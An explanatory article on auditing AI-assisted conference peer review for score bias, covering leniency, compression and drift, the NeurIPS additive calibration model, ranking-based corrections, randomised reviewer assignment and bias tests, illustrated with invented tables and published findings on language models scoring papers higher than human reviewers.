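# Auditing AI-assisted peer review for score bias with the methods used on human reviewers

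## What is being audited, and what counts as bias in a review score?

Peer review is the evaluation of research by other researchers with comparable expertise. Journals and conferences use it to decide what to publish, and funders use it to decide what to support. In computer science, where a conference paper often counts for as much as a journal article, a decision is usually based on a handful of reports. Each report contains one reviewer's written assessment of the paper and numerical scores.

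Some reviewers score more harshly than others, and organisers have long used statistical audits to find out how much this matters. Many reviewers now also use large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A report is AI-assisted if the reviewer used a language model for any part of it, from polishing to drafting. It is AI-generated if a model produces both the text and the score without human judgement. Some studies find that AI-assisted reports give higher scores than human-written reports on the same papers. The score advantage is the average gap between them. Whether audits designed for human reviewers can detect, measure and correct this advantage depends partly on how a review score comes about.

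### One paper's path to a decision

In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied one of the largest conferences, the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It received 24,661 papers from 76,159 authors, had 17,886 reviewers, and accepted 26.6% of the papers. Its main track collected 90,822 reports, just under four per paper.

*What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (Kuznetsov, Afzal and colleagues, 2024) describes a paper's usual route through such a conference, which varies little between venues. Authors upload an anonymous manuscript. The program chairs, who run the reviewing, screen out papers that break the rules on length, format or anonymity. Reviewers, many of whom have papers of their own under review, then bid by marking the submissions they would like to read. The organisers combine these bids with automatic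 matching by topic, exclude conflicts of interest and assign three to five reviewers to each paper. One reviewer typically handles three to six papers, which is very little evidence for judging whether that reviewer scores harshly.

Each reviewer first works alone. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, 2026) asks reviewers for an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), a confidence score from 1 to 5, and ratings out of four for quality, clarity, significance and originality. On the overall scale, 3 means "borderline reject" and 4 means "borderline accept", so raising a score from 3 to 4 changes the reviewer's recommendation, while raising it from 5 to 6 does not. Averaging review scores treats the two steps as equal, a simplification that Kim and colleagues adopt and acknowledge.

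At NeurIPS, the area chair, a senior reviewer who oversees the paper's reports, next writes an initial assessment listing what the authors would have to answer. The authors reply before reviewers can see or respond to anything. The reviewers and area chair then discuss the paper, first with the authors and then without them. Reviewers may revise their reports and scores during this process. The area chair writes a recommendation and discusses it with a senior area chair, whose job includes keeping decisions consistent across chairs. The program chairs make the final decision.

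An auditor has to choose between studying initial and final scores. Reviewers give initial scores independently but settle on final scores after reading one another's reviews, which may narrow the gaps between them. Scores also don't fully determine decisions. NeurIPS asks area chairs not to focus too much on the scores and to look carefully at the comments, so a chair may discount a high score that is weakly argued.

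Much research on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems reliable and under control, passes through these same conferences and reviewers. NeurIPS also has a separate track for evaluations and datasets, where tests of what AI models can do might be submitted, and that track has its own rules on reviewers' use of AI. Inaccurate scores can lead to bad work being approved by mistake, which Kuznetsov and colleagues point out can misguide later research and misinform policy.

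### What reviewers use language models for

"AI-assisted" reviewing covers very different activities. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, 662 of 1,311 ICML reviewers (50.5%) reported using a language model at some point. The most common use was editing or polishing text the reviewer had written (73.8%), followed by understanding the paper (66.5%) and looking into related work (37.5%). Some reviewers whose rules allowed limited help went further, using a model to check technical correctness (40.7%), brainstorm feedback or questions (24.2%), draft an outline or parts of the report (16.2%) or identify strengths and weaknesses (14.8%). The survey had no answer option for letting the model choose the score, though one respondent thought they may sometimes have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

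These kinds of help probably affect scores differently. A reviewer who settles on a 3 and then asks a model to fix the grammar will still submit a 3. Help with understanding a paper can raise or lower its score, because a clear explanation may correct the reviewer's misreading of a proof or reveal a gap the reviewer had missed. Suggested criticisms may not lower scores. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 raised a median of 36 separate concerns per report, against 11 for human reviewers, and still gave higher scores. Drafting carries more risk because a draft implies a verdict, and the reviewer may choose a score to match. When the model chooses the score, its scoring tendencies enter the record directly.

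The same request for criticisms is also less likely to shift a score that the reviewer has already written down. The boundary between support and judgement can be hard to draw. In 2026, for example, ICML let some reviewers ask a model clarifying questions about a paper but not ask it for a summary. Conference organisers still agree on the principle. *Beyond Detection* (Chakravorti, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 area chairs and program chairs and an analysis of 448 social media posts. It reports broad acceptance of AI for tasks such as improving clarity, and broad agreement that people should judge novelty, contribution and acceptance.

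Written policies range from total bans to official AI reviews. Among 63 leading AI conferences whose rules Fichtl and colleagues collected in May 2026, 51% allowed partial AI use, 21% prohibited AI use and 27% had no policy; of 48 medical journals, 58% prohibited it. ISCA, a computer architecture conference, forbids any AI assistance on grounds of confidentiality in its *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools*. Kim and colleagues report that many venues, including *Nature*, allow help with language only. Others also allow background help, such as explaining concepts or checking proofs. QIP, a quantum information conference, permits AI as an assistant under its *Policy for AI in Reviewing* if reviewers evaluate the paper themselves, verify what they rely on and disclose the use. In 2026, ICML ran two policies side by side, one banning AI and one allowing limited use. NeurIPS built a model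 into its reviewing site for an experiment. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), in its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, requires reviewers who use a model to also submit the original assessment they wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. An auditor could use this record to see what the reviewer thought before using the model. Rules are still changing. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) announces clearer boundaries for AI assistance at a conference on fairness and accountability, and *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that a human-computer interaction conference is piloting itself. AISTATS, a statistics and AI conference, plans to send authors an AI review together with the human ones for its 2027 conference, according to the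 timetable in its *Call for Papers*.

### Leniency, compression, inflation and drift

In this example with invented numbers, three reviewers score the same three papers on a scale from 1 to 6. One of them, Anna, scores the unchanged papers again a year later.

| Paper | Anna | Ben | Carla | Anna, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Middling | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Strong | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
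| Average | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Ben differs from Anna in leniency, the constant amount by which one reviewer scores above or below others, whatever the paper. Statisticians who study examiners usually call this severity, the term used in *Item response theory model highlighting rating scale of a rubric* (Uto, Tsuruta and colleagues, 2024). Subtracting one point from each of Ben's scores makes the two columns match, but the table doesn't show whether Ben is generous or Anna is harsh. Language models also differ from one another in leniency. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a 2026 audit of twelve language-model judges scoring essays, the judges' severity spanned 219 points on a scale of 1,000.

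Carla's average equals Anna's, so comparing averages would show no difference between them. But Carla's scores are compressed, meaning that she uses a narrow part of the scale and gives weak and strong papers similar scores. Her highest and lowest scores are two points apart, while Anna's are four points apart. Subtracting a constant from Carla's scores would not fix this. Stretching them away from the middle would work here, but only because the invented numbers contain no noise, and it would not help with a reviewer who gave every paper a 3. Compression can also look like leniency. Carla scores the weak paper a point higher than Anna does, so an audit that happened to sample mostly weak papers would record her as generous.

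The two faults show up separately in real models. Fichtl and colleagues had three models review 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, which human reviewers had scored at 4.3 on average on a scale that runs to 10. GPT-5 averaged 6.8, and the open models Llama 4 and Qwen3 both averaged 7.9. GPT-5's scores still tracked the human ones, with a correlation of 0.62 (1 would be perfect). It scored accepted papers 0.87 points above rejected ones, roughly half the human gap of 1.53. The gap was −0.03 for Llama and 0.09 for Qwen. Subtracting the excess from GPT-5's scores would therefore leave a usable ranking, though with smaller gaps between papers, while Llama's corrected scores would still barely distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones. The comparison favors the human reviewers, because the conference's decisions drew on their scores. The models' reviews were also entirely AI-generated, so they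 show what a model contributes when nobody corrects it.

*Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, a 2026 review of how hospitals rate nurses, points out that similar scores may reflect similar performance, so a narrow range is not always a fault. If Carla's three papers were close in quality, Anna would be the one exaggerating the differences between them.

The last column covers change over time. Score inflation is a rise in scores without a matching rise in the quality of the papers, and drift is a change over time in the quality that a given score stands for. Anna's second round shows both, since her average has gone from 3 to 4 on identical papers and a 4 now stands for the quality that used to get a 3. If next year's papers were all better and Anna still averaged 3, there would be drift without inflation, because a 3 would stand for a better paper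 than before. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, uses "drift" for changes in an individual rater's severity over time. A conference's scores can also drift without any reviewer's severity changing, if reviewers like Ben replace reviewers like Anna.

Conferences, unlike Anna, mostly get new papers each year, so score inflation is hard to establish. Authors now get AI help before they submit. In *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) offered authors automated feedback before the deadline, and they report that at ICML 31% of responding authors with experimental results had run new experiments because of it. Higher scores after such a programme might be deserved. Comparing reviewers with each other can't show whether they are if all the reviewers have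 shifted together. *Reliability of AI Agents*, a 2026 study in which human reviewers score an AI agent's work in batches, acknowledges that a drift shared by its reviewers would look exactly like a change in the agent.

### When a difference in scores is a bias

Suppose three human-written reports each give a paper a 3 and an AI-assisted report gives it a 5. The model may have overpraised the paper and the reviewer accepted its assessment. Or the first three reviewers may have misread the main theorem, while the fourth understood it after asking a model to explain it. The scores are the same in both cases, so they can't show which happened. Calling the 5 biased requires some idea of what the score should have been, and there is no true quality score to compare it with.

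Human reports are an unreliable standard. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reports identified a deliberately inserted flaw, while GPT-4, now an old model, could identify certain flaws. Area chairs' ratings of reports reflect how good the reports look, and AI-written text may look better without being more accurate. An earlier experiment cited in the same paper found that evaluators gave higher ratings to reports that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information. Final decisions cannot serve as the standard either, because the scores being audited helped determine them.

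An audit can still test whether AI-assisted and human-written reports differ in score. A within-paper comparison needs no measure of the paper's quality, because both kinds of report are on the same paper, but it does require knowing which reports were AI-assisted.

Determining whether AI use caused the difference is harder, because reviewers choose whether to use a model, and those who do may already be busier, less experienced or more generous. If Ben normally scores a point higher than Anna and only he uses a model, his scores will be a point higher even if the model has no effect on them. To separate the model's effect from differences between reviewers, auditors need either random assignment of AI use or good evidence of how the same reviewers score without AI.

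A causal effect of AI use on scores does not show whether AI use made decisions worse. Suppose each AI-assisted report adds half a point and every paper receives four reports. If all papers had the same number of AI-assisted reports, their order would not change, and a conference that accepts a fixed share by average score would accept the same papers. The harm arises when some papers get more AI-assisted reports than others. Of two equally good papers, one with three AI-assisted reports would average 0.375 points more than one with none. That is about half the standard deviation of average paper scores at ICML 2026, which is enough to matter near the cutoff. Compression can do harm even without a score advantage. Carla's average is normal, but her scores still help weak papers and hurt strong ones.

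AI use could also raise scores and improve decisions if it mostly corrected unfair readings. Planted errors offer a partial test, because the experimenter knows what a careful reviewer should have found. They are much less useful for judging whether a sound paper is important enough to accept, which many borderline decisions depend on.

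## How do conferences detect lenient and harsh reviewers?

Because nobody knows a paper's true quality, organisers judge a reviewer's leniency by comparing the reviewer's scores with those others gave the same papers. A high average is not enough evidence, since the reviewer may have received good papers. In 2014 NeurIPS warned reviewers not to assume that their papers were an unbiased sample, and told them not to adjust their scores to balance high and low ones. Calibration uses other reviewers' scores to estimate how much of a high average comes from the reviewer and how much from the papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that NeurIPS chairs have calibrated scores since at least 2005.

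### The additive model

John Platt, who chaired the conference in 2006, and Chris Burges wrote down the model that NeurIPS chairs later built on. Zoubin Ghahramani and Max Welling used a Bayesian extension of it in 2013, and Cortes and Lawrence, the program chairs in 2014, used a similar one. It treats each score as a sum:

score = paper quality + reviewer offset + individual opinion

Paper quality is the part of the score that all of a paper's reviewers share. It measures their agreement, so if they all miss the same flaw, the model's estimate of quality will be too high. The reviewer offset measures leniency. Individual opinion is whatever remains, which includes the reviewer's expertise and taste but also any misreading. Each reviewer scores a paper only once, so the model can't separate considered disagreement from carelessness.

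The model has more unknowns than data. For NeurIPS 2014, around 6,000 scores were available to estimate roughly 9,000 unknowns: a quality for each of 1,678 papers, an offset for each of 1,474 reviewers and an opinion for each score. Platt and Burges used regularised least squares, which finds the values that best reproduce the scores while penalising extreme values. The Bayesian version instead assumes that qualities, offsets and opinions each follow a bell curve. It first estimates only four numbers: the overall average score and the variance, or spread, of each of the three parts.

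The variances can be estimated from how scores vary together. If different reviewers' scores for the same paper tend to be high or low together, papers differ in quality. If one reviewer's scores for different papers tend to be high or low together, beyond what the papers' other scores explain, reviewers differ in leniency. Opinion accounts for the remaining variance. Cortes and Lawrence obtained these variances for 2014, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

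| Part of the score | Variance | Standard deviation (points) | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper quality | 1.28 | 1.13 | 45.9% |
| Reviewer offset | 0.24 | 0.49 | 8.6% |
| Individual opinion | 1.27 | 1.13 | 45.5% |

The variance of 0.24 means that a typical reviewer scored about half a point above or below the average reviewer. The 1.28 means that papers typically differed from the average paper by a little over a point, and the 1.27 means that a reviewer's opinion of a particular paper typically moved its score by about as much. These opinions had about five times the variance of leniency, so after each reviewer's leniency offset is removed, they still account for about half of the remaining variation in scores.

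This limits what calibration can achieve. If each paper has three reports by different reviewers, the 2014 variances imply that quality accounts for 72% of the variation in the papers' average scores. If the chairs knew every reviewer's offset exactly and subtracted it, that share would rise to 75%. The gain is small on average, though it could matter a lot to a borderline paper with three harsh reviewers.

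NeurIPS removed only the estimated offset from each score and kept the reviewer's opinion. Cortes and Lawrence warn against trying to eliminate subjective judgement, because committees that agree can still be wrong. Their example is two committees that both accept papers for having many references.

### What four reports can show

The model can compare two reviewers only if shared papers link them, directly or through other reviewers. In the invented table above, Ben averaged 4 and Anna averaged 3 on the same papers, so the difference came from the reviewers. If they had scored different papers, Ben could have been more generous or could have had better papers. One paper in common would allow a direct comparison. The model can also compare them indirectly if Ben shares a paper with a third reviewer who shares another with Anna.

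If two groups of reviewers have no papers in common, many combinations of paper quality and reviewer offset fit the scores equally well. Adding a point to the quality of every paper in one group and subtracting a point from the offset of every reviewer there leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. A Bayesian model still produces a single answer because, in place of shared papers, it relies on the assumption that both groups' papers come from one bell curve and both groups' reviewers from another. Roos, Rothe and Scheuermann (2011), in *How to Calibrate the Scores of Biased Reviewers by Quadratic Programming*, call reviewers "blindfolded" because each sees only a small fraction of the submissions. Their method estimates all the reviewers' biases and all the papers' "ideal" scores together, so that chains of shared papers can link reviewers who have no paper in common.

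Even with good links, a few reports say little about one reviewer. Suppose the chairs somehow knew each paper's quality, and a reviewer scored four papers one point too high on average. The reviewer may be lenient, or may just have liked these four papers more than most people would. Averaging over four reports reduces the variance of opinion from 1.27 to 1.27/4, or about 0.32, which is still more than the 0.24 for leniency. The model divides the extra point in proportion:

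0.24 / (0.24 + 1.27/4) = 0.43

It therefore estimates that the reviewer is 0.43 points lenient and attributes the other 0.57 to opinion. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls the estimate towards zero. The effect is the same as adding about 5.3 (1.27 divided by 0.24) imaginary reports that show no leniency to each reviewer's real ones. The estimate is still very uncertain. Its 95% range runs from about −0.3 to 1.2, so the chairs could not rule out that the reviewer is slightly harsh.

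In practice, the chairs don't know the papers' quality and have to infer it from the other reports. Suppose each of the four papers has two other reports, all by different reviewers about whom the chairs know nothing else. If the reviewer scores the papers one point above what those reports predict, the estimate of leniency falls to 0.35 points. With no other reports, the estimate would still be 0.27 points for a reviewer whose average is one point above the conference's, only because the model assumes that reviewers draw from the same pool of papers.

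The next table shows how the estimate improves with more reports in the earlier, simpler case where quality is known. All its figures use the 2014 variances.

| Reports by one reviewer | Estimated leniency, if scores average one point too high | Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation, points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| 80 | 0.94 | 0.12 |

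A reviewer could realistically write five reports or eighty. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the Swiss National Science Foundation, a research funder, uses the same kind of model. The paper simulates the funder with ten reviewers who each score 80 of 350 proposals, and a computer science conference with 1,000 reviewers who each score five papers. A funder's variances would differ from those of NeurIPS, but a funder with a small panel has far more evidence about each member.

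A conference could collect more evidence by following its reviewers over several years. Someone who reviews four papers a year writes 20 reports in five years. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) suggests that a profile built from a reviewer's past reports could help area chairs interpret scores from unusually strict or lenient reviewers, if it has enough history and adjusts for which papers the reviewer received. However, a reviewer's severity may change over those years. Profiles of individuals also cannot make scores comparable between research areas with different standards. Few reviewers work in two distant areas, so few shared papers connect those areas.

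Outsiders usually can't build these profiles because they don't know which reports came from the same person. Two 2026 studies used public scores alone. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) separates paper quality from reviewer noise in 134,912 ICLR reports from 2017 to 2025. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) fits a model to first-round scores and estimates that two readings of the same ICLR 2027 paper correlate at only 0.19. The model doesn't use reviewer identities, so it combines leniency and individual opinion in a single noise term. A low correlation could come from a few very harsh reviewers or from ordinary disagreement, which would call for different remedies.

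Chairs can estimate the average leniency of a large group precisely even when they have little evidence about each reviewer. If 500 reviewers wrote four reports each, and the chairs knew the papers' quality, the standard error of the group's average leniency would be about 0.03 points. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found that reports submitted after the deadline had higher scores and slightly lower confidence than those submitted on time. An auditor could add a term for lateness or AI assistance to the additive model and estimate it from all the reports at once. The term would measure the difference between groups but not its cause, since people who miss deadlines may have been more generous reviewers anyway.

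### When a constant is the wrong correction

The additive model corrects Ben, who scores every paper one point above Anna. It can't correct Carla, whose scores are compressed. A scale-and-shift model gives each reviewer a second number, which stretches or squeezes the scale:

score = slope × paper quality + offset

If we take Anna's scores as the measure of quality, we can work out Carla's slope and offset from two papers. Carla gave the weak paper a 2 where Anna gave it a 1, and the strong paper a 4 where Anna gave it a 5, so her slope is 0.5 and her offset is 1.5. These values also fit the middling paper, which both reviewers scored 3, since 0.5 × 3 + 1.5 = 3. If that had been the only paper they both reviewed, Carla would have looked perfectly calibrated.

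Tan, Bei and colleagues (2021), in *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews*, worked out how much overlap this kind of correction needs. Their method searches for the paper qualities and reviewer scoring functions that fit the observed scores with the smallest total squared error. They proved that, for scale-and-shift reviewers whose scores contain no noise, the method recovers every paper's quality, up to a common choice of scale, if and only if all the reviewers' scales can be linked through pairs of shared papers. Two reviewers who share two papers can be merged into one "reviewer" covering every paper either of them read. The merged reviewer can then absorb a third who shares two papers with it, and so on until one group covers the whole conference. For a purely additive model without noise, one shared paper at each step is enough.

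Real scores contain noise, and estimating a slope as well as an offset makes the correction more sensitive to it. Suppose Carla had given the weak paper a 3. Her estimated slope would drop to 0.25, and her offset would rise to 2.75. Converting a later score of 5 from Carla to Anna's scale would then give a 9, on a scale that ends at 6. Shrinkage can prevent such results by moving Carla's slope back towards everyone else's, but this leaves much of her compression in place. Tan and colleagues found that their method selected the best papers more accurately than simple averaging in all their experiments, but those experiments used synthetic data. They also allow for more flexible scoring functions, but caution that a very flexible function can fit the existing scores well and generalise poorly.

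Wang and Shah (2019) object to the whole approach in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*. They argue that people's miscalibration is often much more complex than a constant offset or a linear function, and that conferences have too few scores to estimate it. The title describes a reviewer who gives a 1 where a colleague gives a 2, but a 9 where the colleague gives a 3. Another reviewer might use most of the scale consistently but never give the top score. Subtracting that reviewer's average offset would help some papers and hurt others.

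A conference can discard the scores and keep only each reviewer's ranking of the papers. Leniency and compression don't affect the ranking, as long as the reviewer gives better papers higher scores. Wang and Shah proved that the scores contain useful information beyond the ranking, even if the miscalibration can take any form that preserves the order. In their simplest case, two papers are randomly assigned to two reviewers, one each, so there is no ranking to use. Always choosing the paper with the higher score can be no better than tossing a coin, because one reviewer's scores may all be higher than the other's.

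Their solution is to choose the higher-scored paper with a probability that grows with the gap between the scores. In one of their examples, the first reviewer would give the worse paper a 1 and the better one a 5, while the second would give them a 6 and an 8. If the first reviewer gets the worse paper, the scores are 1 and 8, and the better paper is ahead by 7. If the first reviewer gets the better paper, the scores are 5 and 6, and the worse paper is ahead by 1. Always choosing the higher score is right half the time, while their method is right about 59% of the time with one of the formulas they suggest. The proof shows that scores carry information which rankings lack. However, the method doesn't estimate either reviewer's leniency, and a conference might struggle to defend decisions that depend partly on a random draw.

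*From Authors to Reviewers* (2025) tries to use both scores and rankings. It models each reviewer with their own bias and amount of noise, and assumes that reviewers adjust their scores to match their own ranking of the papers they read. A ranking is a good defence against leniency because adding a point to all of a reviewer's scores doesn't change it. For the same reason, a ranking alone can't show whether the reviewer's favourite was an excellent paper or only the best of a poor batch.

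### Normalisation at ICML 2012 and what came after

John Langford, a program chair of ICML 2012, tried reviewer normalisation there and "generally found it significantly harmful", as quoted by Wang and Shah. He thought the main difficulty was the quality of the papers a reviewer receives. The simplest form of normalisation gives every reviewer the same average score. ICML 2012 used four levels, from strong reject (1) to strong accept (4). If a reviewer received four excellent papers and accurately gave two of them a 3 and two a 4, lowering that reviewer's average to 2.5 would take a full point off each score.

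A mistake of that size would have affected a paper's chance of acceptance. Papers typically had three reports, according to *ICML acceptance statistics* (2012), a post on Langford's blog. Taking one point off one report would therefore lower a paper's average score by a third of a point. The post gives the chance of acceptance as 90% for papers with an average of 3.0, 48% at 2.67, and about 8% at 2.33.

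The additive model is less prone to this error because it compares a reviewer's high scores with the other reports on the same papers. If the other reviewers also liked the four papers, the model attributes most of the high average to the papers' quality. Langford's experience is therefore a stronger argument against equalising averages than against the NeurIPS method. It still applies to the NeurIPS method when reviewers have few papers and little overlap, because the model then relies on the assumption that all reviewers' papers come from the same pool. Wang and Shah report no figures for the harm at ICML, so its size is unclear. NeurIPS reduced the risk by showing area chairs the calibrated scores beside the original ones.

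The International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN) was similarly cautious in 2025. *The IJCNN 2025 Review Process* (Scarpiniti and Comminiello, 2026) describes how the chairs fitted the additive model to 18,996 reports on 5,526 papers, then ranked all the papers twice, once by original scores and once by calibrated scores. The chairs directly accepted papers that did well in both rankings and rejected those that did badly in both. Where the rankings disagreed, they consulted the reports and the area chair's recommendation.

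This use of calibration does little harm when the estimates are wrong, because a person reads the reports before the correction can change a decision. The estimates were probably weak, since IJCNN reviewers had only 2.41 papers each on average. At the 2014 NeurIPS variances, the estimate for a reviewer with that many reports would keep only about 31% of the apparent leniency. Scarpiniti and Comminiello don't report the variances for their own conference or how many decisions calibration changed, so their account shows that a large conference can run the method but not that its decisions improved.

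ICML has turned to a different source of information, the authors. An author with several submissions ranks them by quality but doesn't score them, and the Isotonic Mechanism changes the papers' average scores as little as possible to make them agree with that ranking. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of four papers with scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3. The author ranks the third paper above the second but otherwise agrees with the reviewers' order. The mechanism gives both of those papers 5.5, the average of their scores, so the adjusted scores are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.

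In the 2023 experiment, 1,342 authors ranked their 2,592 submissions, and the rankings had no effect on decisions. For each paper, Su and colleagues picked one review score at random, adjusted it using the authors' rankings and checked how well it predicted the average of the paper's other scores. With one method of combining co-authors' rankings, the adjustment reduced the mean squared error by about 21%, from 2.57 to 2.02. The other two methods reduced it by 19% and 23%. This is good evidence that authors know something useful about their papers. But the test adjusted a single score, while conferences average three or four, which already removes some of the noise. The test also measured accuracy against other reviewers' scores, so it can't show whether the adjusted scores were closer to a paper's real merit.

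The benefits are also uneven. Only 24.3% of ICML 2023 authors had more than one submission, although 77% of papers had at least one such author. *Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a reply to critics, reports that the error fell from 2.16 to 1.00 for authors who ranked 17 papers, but only from 2.55 to 2.17 for authors with two. Splitting long rankings into smaller blocks by topic narrowed this difference. Authors may also rank strategically once the rankings count, for example by placing a borderline paper above one that seems sure of acceptance, or by favouring the work of a job-seeking student. In the 2023 survey, 59.4% of authors said they would probably give the same ranking if it counted.

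ICML 2026 gave authors' rankings of their own papers a limited role in review. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, by Su and Su, explains that the conference compares each paper's projected score with its score before the authors reply to the reviewers. Area chairs see only a category for the size of the discrepancy, not whether the authors thought the paper underrated or overrated. They can then re-examine the reports or recruit another reviewer. The conference also ran a randomised experiment on how the length of an author's ranking affects the results, and *Rejoinder*, dated May, promised findings later in 2026. That experiment should clarify who benefits from the mechanism. Testing whether extra scrutiny of the flagged papers leads to better decisions would require a separate comparison with similar papers that were not flagged to area chairs.

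The policy's stated aim is to identify low-quality reviews, but area chairs can't tell from a large discrepancy which reviewer caused it. The mechanism also misses any leniency that affects all of an author's papers equally, because it doesn't change the total of the author's scores, which is 22 in the example. If generous reviewers raised the scores of all four papers by a point, the projected scores would also rise by a point, and the discrepancies shown to the area chairs would stay the same.

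## How are reviewer assignment and shifts in scoring standards audited?

Calibration works best when a reviewer's leniency is unrelated to which papers they receive. But conferences don't usually assign papers at random. Their software gives each reviewer-paper pair a similarity score, which typically combines the paper's resemblance to the reviewer's own publications, the overlap in subject areas and the reviewer's bid. It then finds the assignment that maximizes total similarity while keeping every reviewer's workload within a limit.

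As a result, different groups of reviewers see different papers. Suppose reviewers who use language models mostly bid for papers about language models, and these happen to be stronger than average. Their scores would be higher even if AI use had no effect. Comparing reviews of the same paper removes this problem, but those reviewers may still differ in how much they wanted to review it. One may be an expert who bid eagerly, while another was assigned the paper because it needed a reviewer. If eager reviewers give higher scores and reluctant ones use AI more often, the comparison will understate any increase in scores from AI use.

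### Estimating what another assignment would have produced

An auditor can learn about a different assignment rule if the original one was partly random. Some conference organisers added randomness after investigators found rings of reviewers who arranged to receive each other's papers and praise them. These organisers capped the probability that any reviewer would get any particular paper. With a cap of 0.5, even the best-matched reviewer gets the paper at most half the time. The software calculates a probability for every pairing and then draws one assignment. Xu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment*, report that AAAI, a large AI conference, has used this method more than once and that the reviewing platform OpenReview offers it.

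Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, realised that these known probabilities make every such conference a small experiment. They give each report a weight:

weight = probability of the pairing under the new rule / its probability under the rule actually used

Suppose that for each of 100 papers, the software chose with equal probability between a reviewer whose publications closely match the paper and one who bid eagerly for it, and that each kind of reviewer got 50 papers. The close matches rate their own expertise at 4 on average and the eager bidders at 3, so the overall average is 3.5. To estimate the average under a rule that chose the close match 80% of the time, an auditor weights each close match's report by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each eager bidder's report by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The estimate is (50 × 1.6 × 4 + 50 × 0.4 ×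 3)/100 = 3.8.

The method assumes that a report doesn't depend on who else reviews the paper or on what else the reviewer has to read. The first assumption is realistic, because reviewers usually write their reports before seeing the others. Saveski and colleagues did not test the second assumption, which is less certain because a middling paper may look better in a weak batch.

Reweighting also fails when the new rule would create pairings that could not have occurred under the old one, because there are no such reports to reweight. The auditor can still calculate bounds by giving all the missing reports the lowest possible value and then the highest. For example, AAAI reviewers rated their expertise from 0 to 5. If 10% of a new rule's assignments were impossible under the old rule, the bounds on average expertise would be half a point apart, before accounting for sampling error.

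Saveski and colleagues narrow these bounds with two alternative assumptions. The first is that if one reviewer-paper pairing rates at least as high as another on bid, text similarity and subject match, its reviewer has at least as much expertise. This is only a rough guide, since it held for about 76% of the comparable observed pairings at AAAI and 80% at a smaller workshop. The second is that reviewers in similar pairings have similar expertise.

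The workshop, on a privacy technique, had 95 papers and 35 reviewers, and its organisers gave text similarity and reviewers' bids equal weight. Raising the weight on text to 0.75 would have made little difference to average expertise. Weights between 0.75 and 0.9 would have raised it significantly, even under the widest bounds. Above 0.9, the result was unclear because too many of the pairings had been impossible in the actual assignment. AAAI 2022 had 8,450 papers and 3,145 reviewers at the stage studied, and the choice there was how to weight text similarity against subject areas. Relying mostly on subject areas would have lowered expertise, but it was unclear whether relying more on text than AAAI already did would have raised it.

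Without randomisation, reviewers' expertise would have been about the same at the workshop and slightly higher at AAAI. These results are based on reviewers' ratings of their own expertise and confidence, so they don't show that the reports were more accurate. Expert reviewers can also still be lenient.

An auditor could, for example, estimate how much a paper's average score would change if reviewers' bids counted for less in assignment. But randomly assigning reviewers to papers cannot by itself show whether AI use raises scores, because reviewers still choose whether to use a model.

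How a conference randomises assignments also affects how much an auditor can learn. Xu and colleagues describe a research area with three papers and three equally suitable reviewers, where each reviewer takes one paper. If each pairing's probability is capped at 0.5, the usual software may give each paper only two possible reviewers, so three of the nine pairings can never occur. Giving every pairing a probability of one third makes all nine possible without lowering the expected quality of the matches. Their method favours this kind of spread. More randomness may also make conferences more willing to release assignment data, because authors would find it harder to work out who reviewed their papers.

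### How a bias test can raise a false alarm

A comparison between randomly chosen groups of reviewers can still be unfair if the assignment software treats the groups differently. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly split 242 reviewers for a conference on web search and data mining into two equal groups. Single-blind reviewers could see the authors' names and affiliations, and double-blind reviewers could not. The software assigned each paper to two reviewers from each group, and 500 papers remained at the end.

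Single-blind reviewers bid for 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 for double-blind reviewers, and their bids leaned towards papers from top universities and companies. Tomkins and colleagues predicted whether a single-blind reviewer would score a paper positively, using the double-blind reviewers' ratings as a measure of its quality. For papers of the same measured quality, the odds of a positive score were 1.63 times as high for those with a famous author, 1.58 times as high for those with an author from a top university and 2.10 times as high for those with an author from a top company.

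The two groups' average scores hardly differed, at −2.07 and −1.90 on a scale from −6 to 6, so comparing only the averages would not have revealed the pattern. AI assistance could also raise scores for some kinds of paper and lower them for others without changing the average.

Tomkins and colleagues warned that the assignment was not random and that readers should interpret the results accordingly. In *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019) examined the problems that this and other features of the experiment could cause. They simulated conferences with no bias and counted how often a test designed to raise false alarms at most 5% of the time detected bias.

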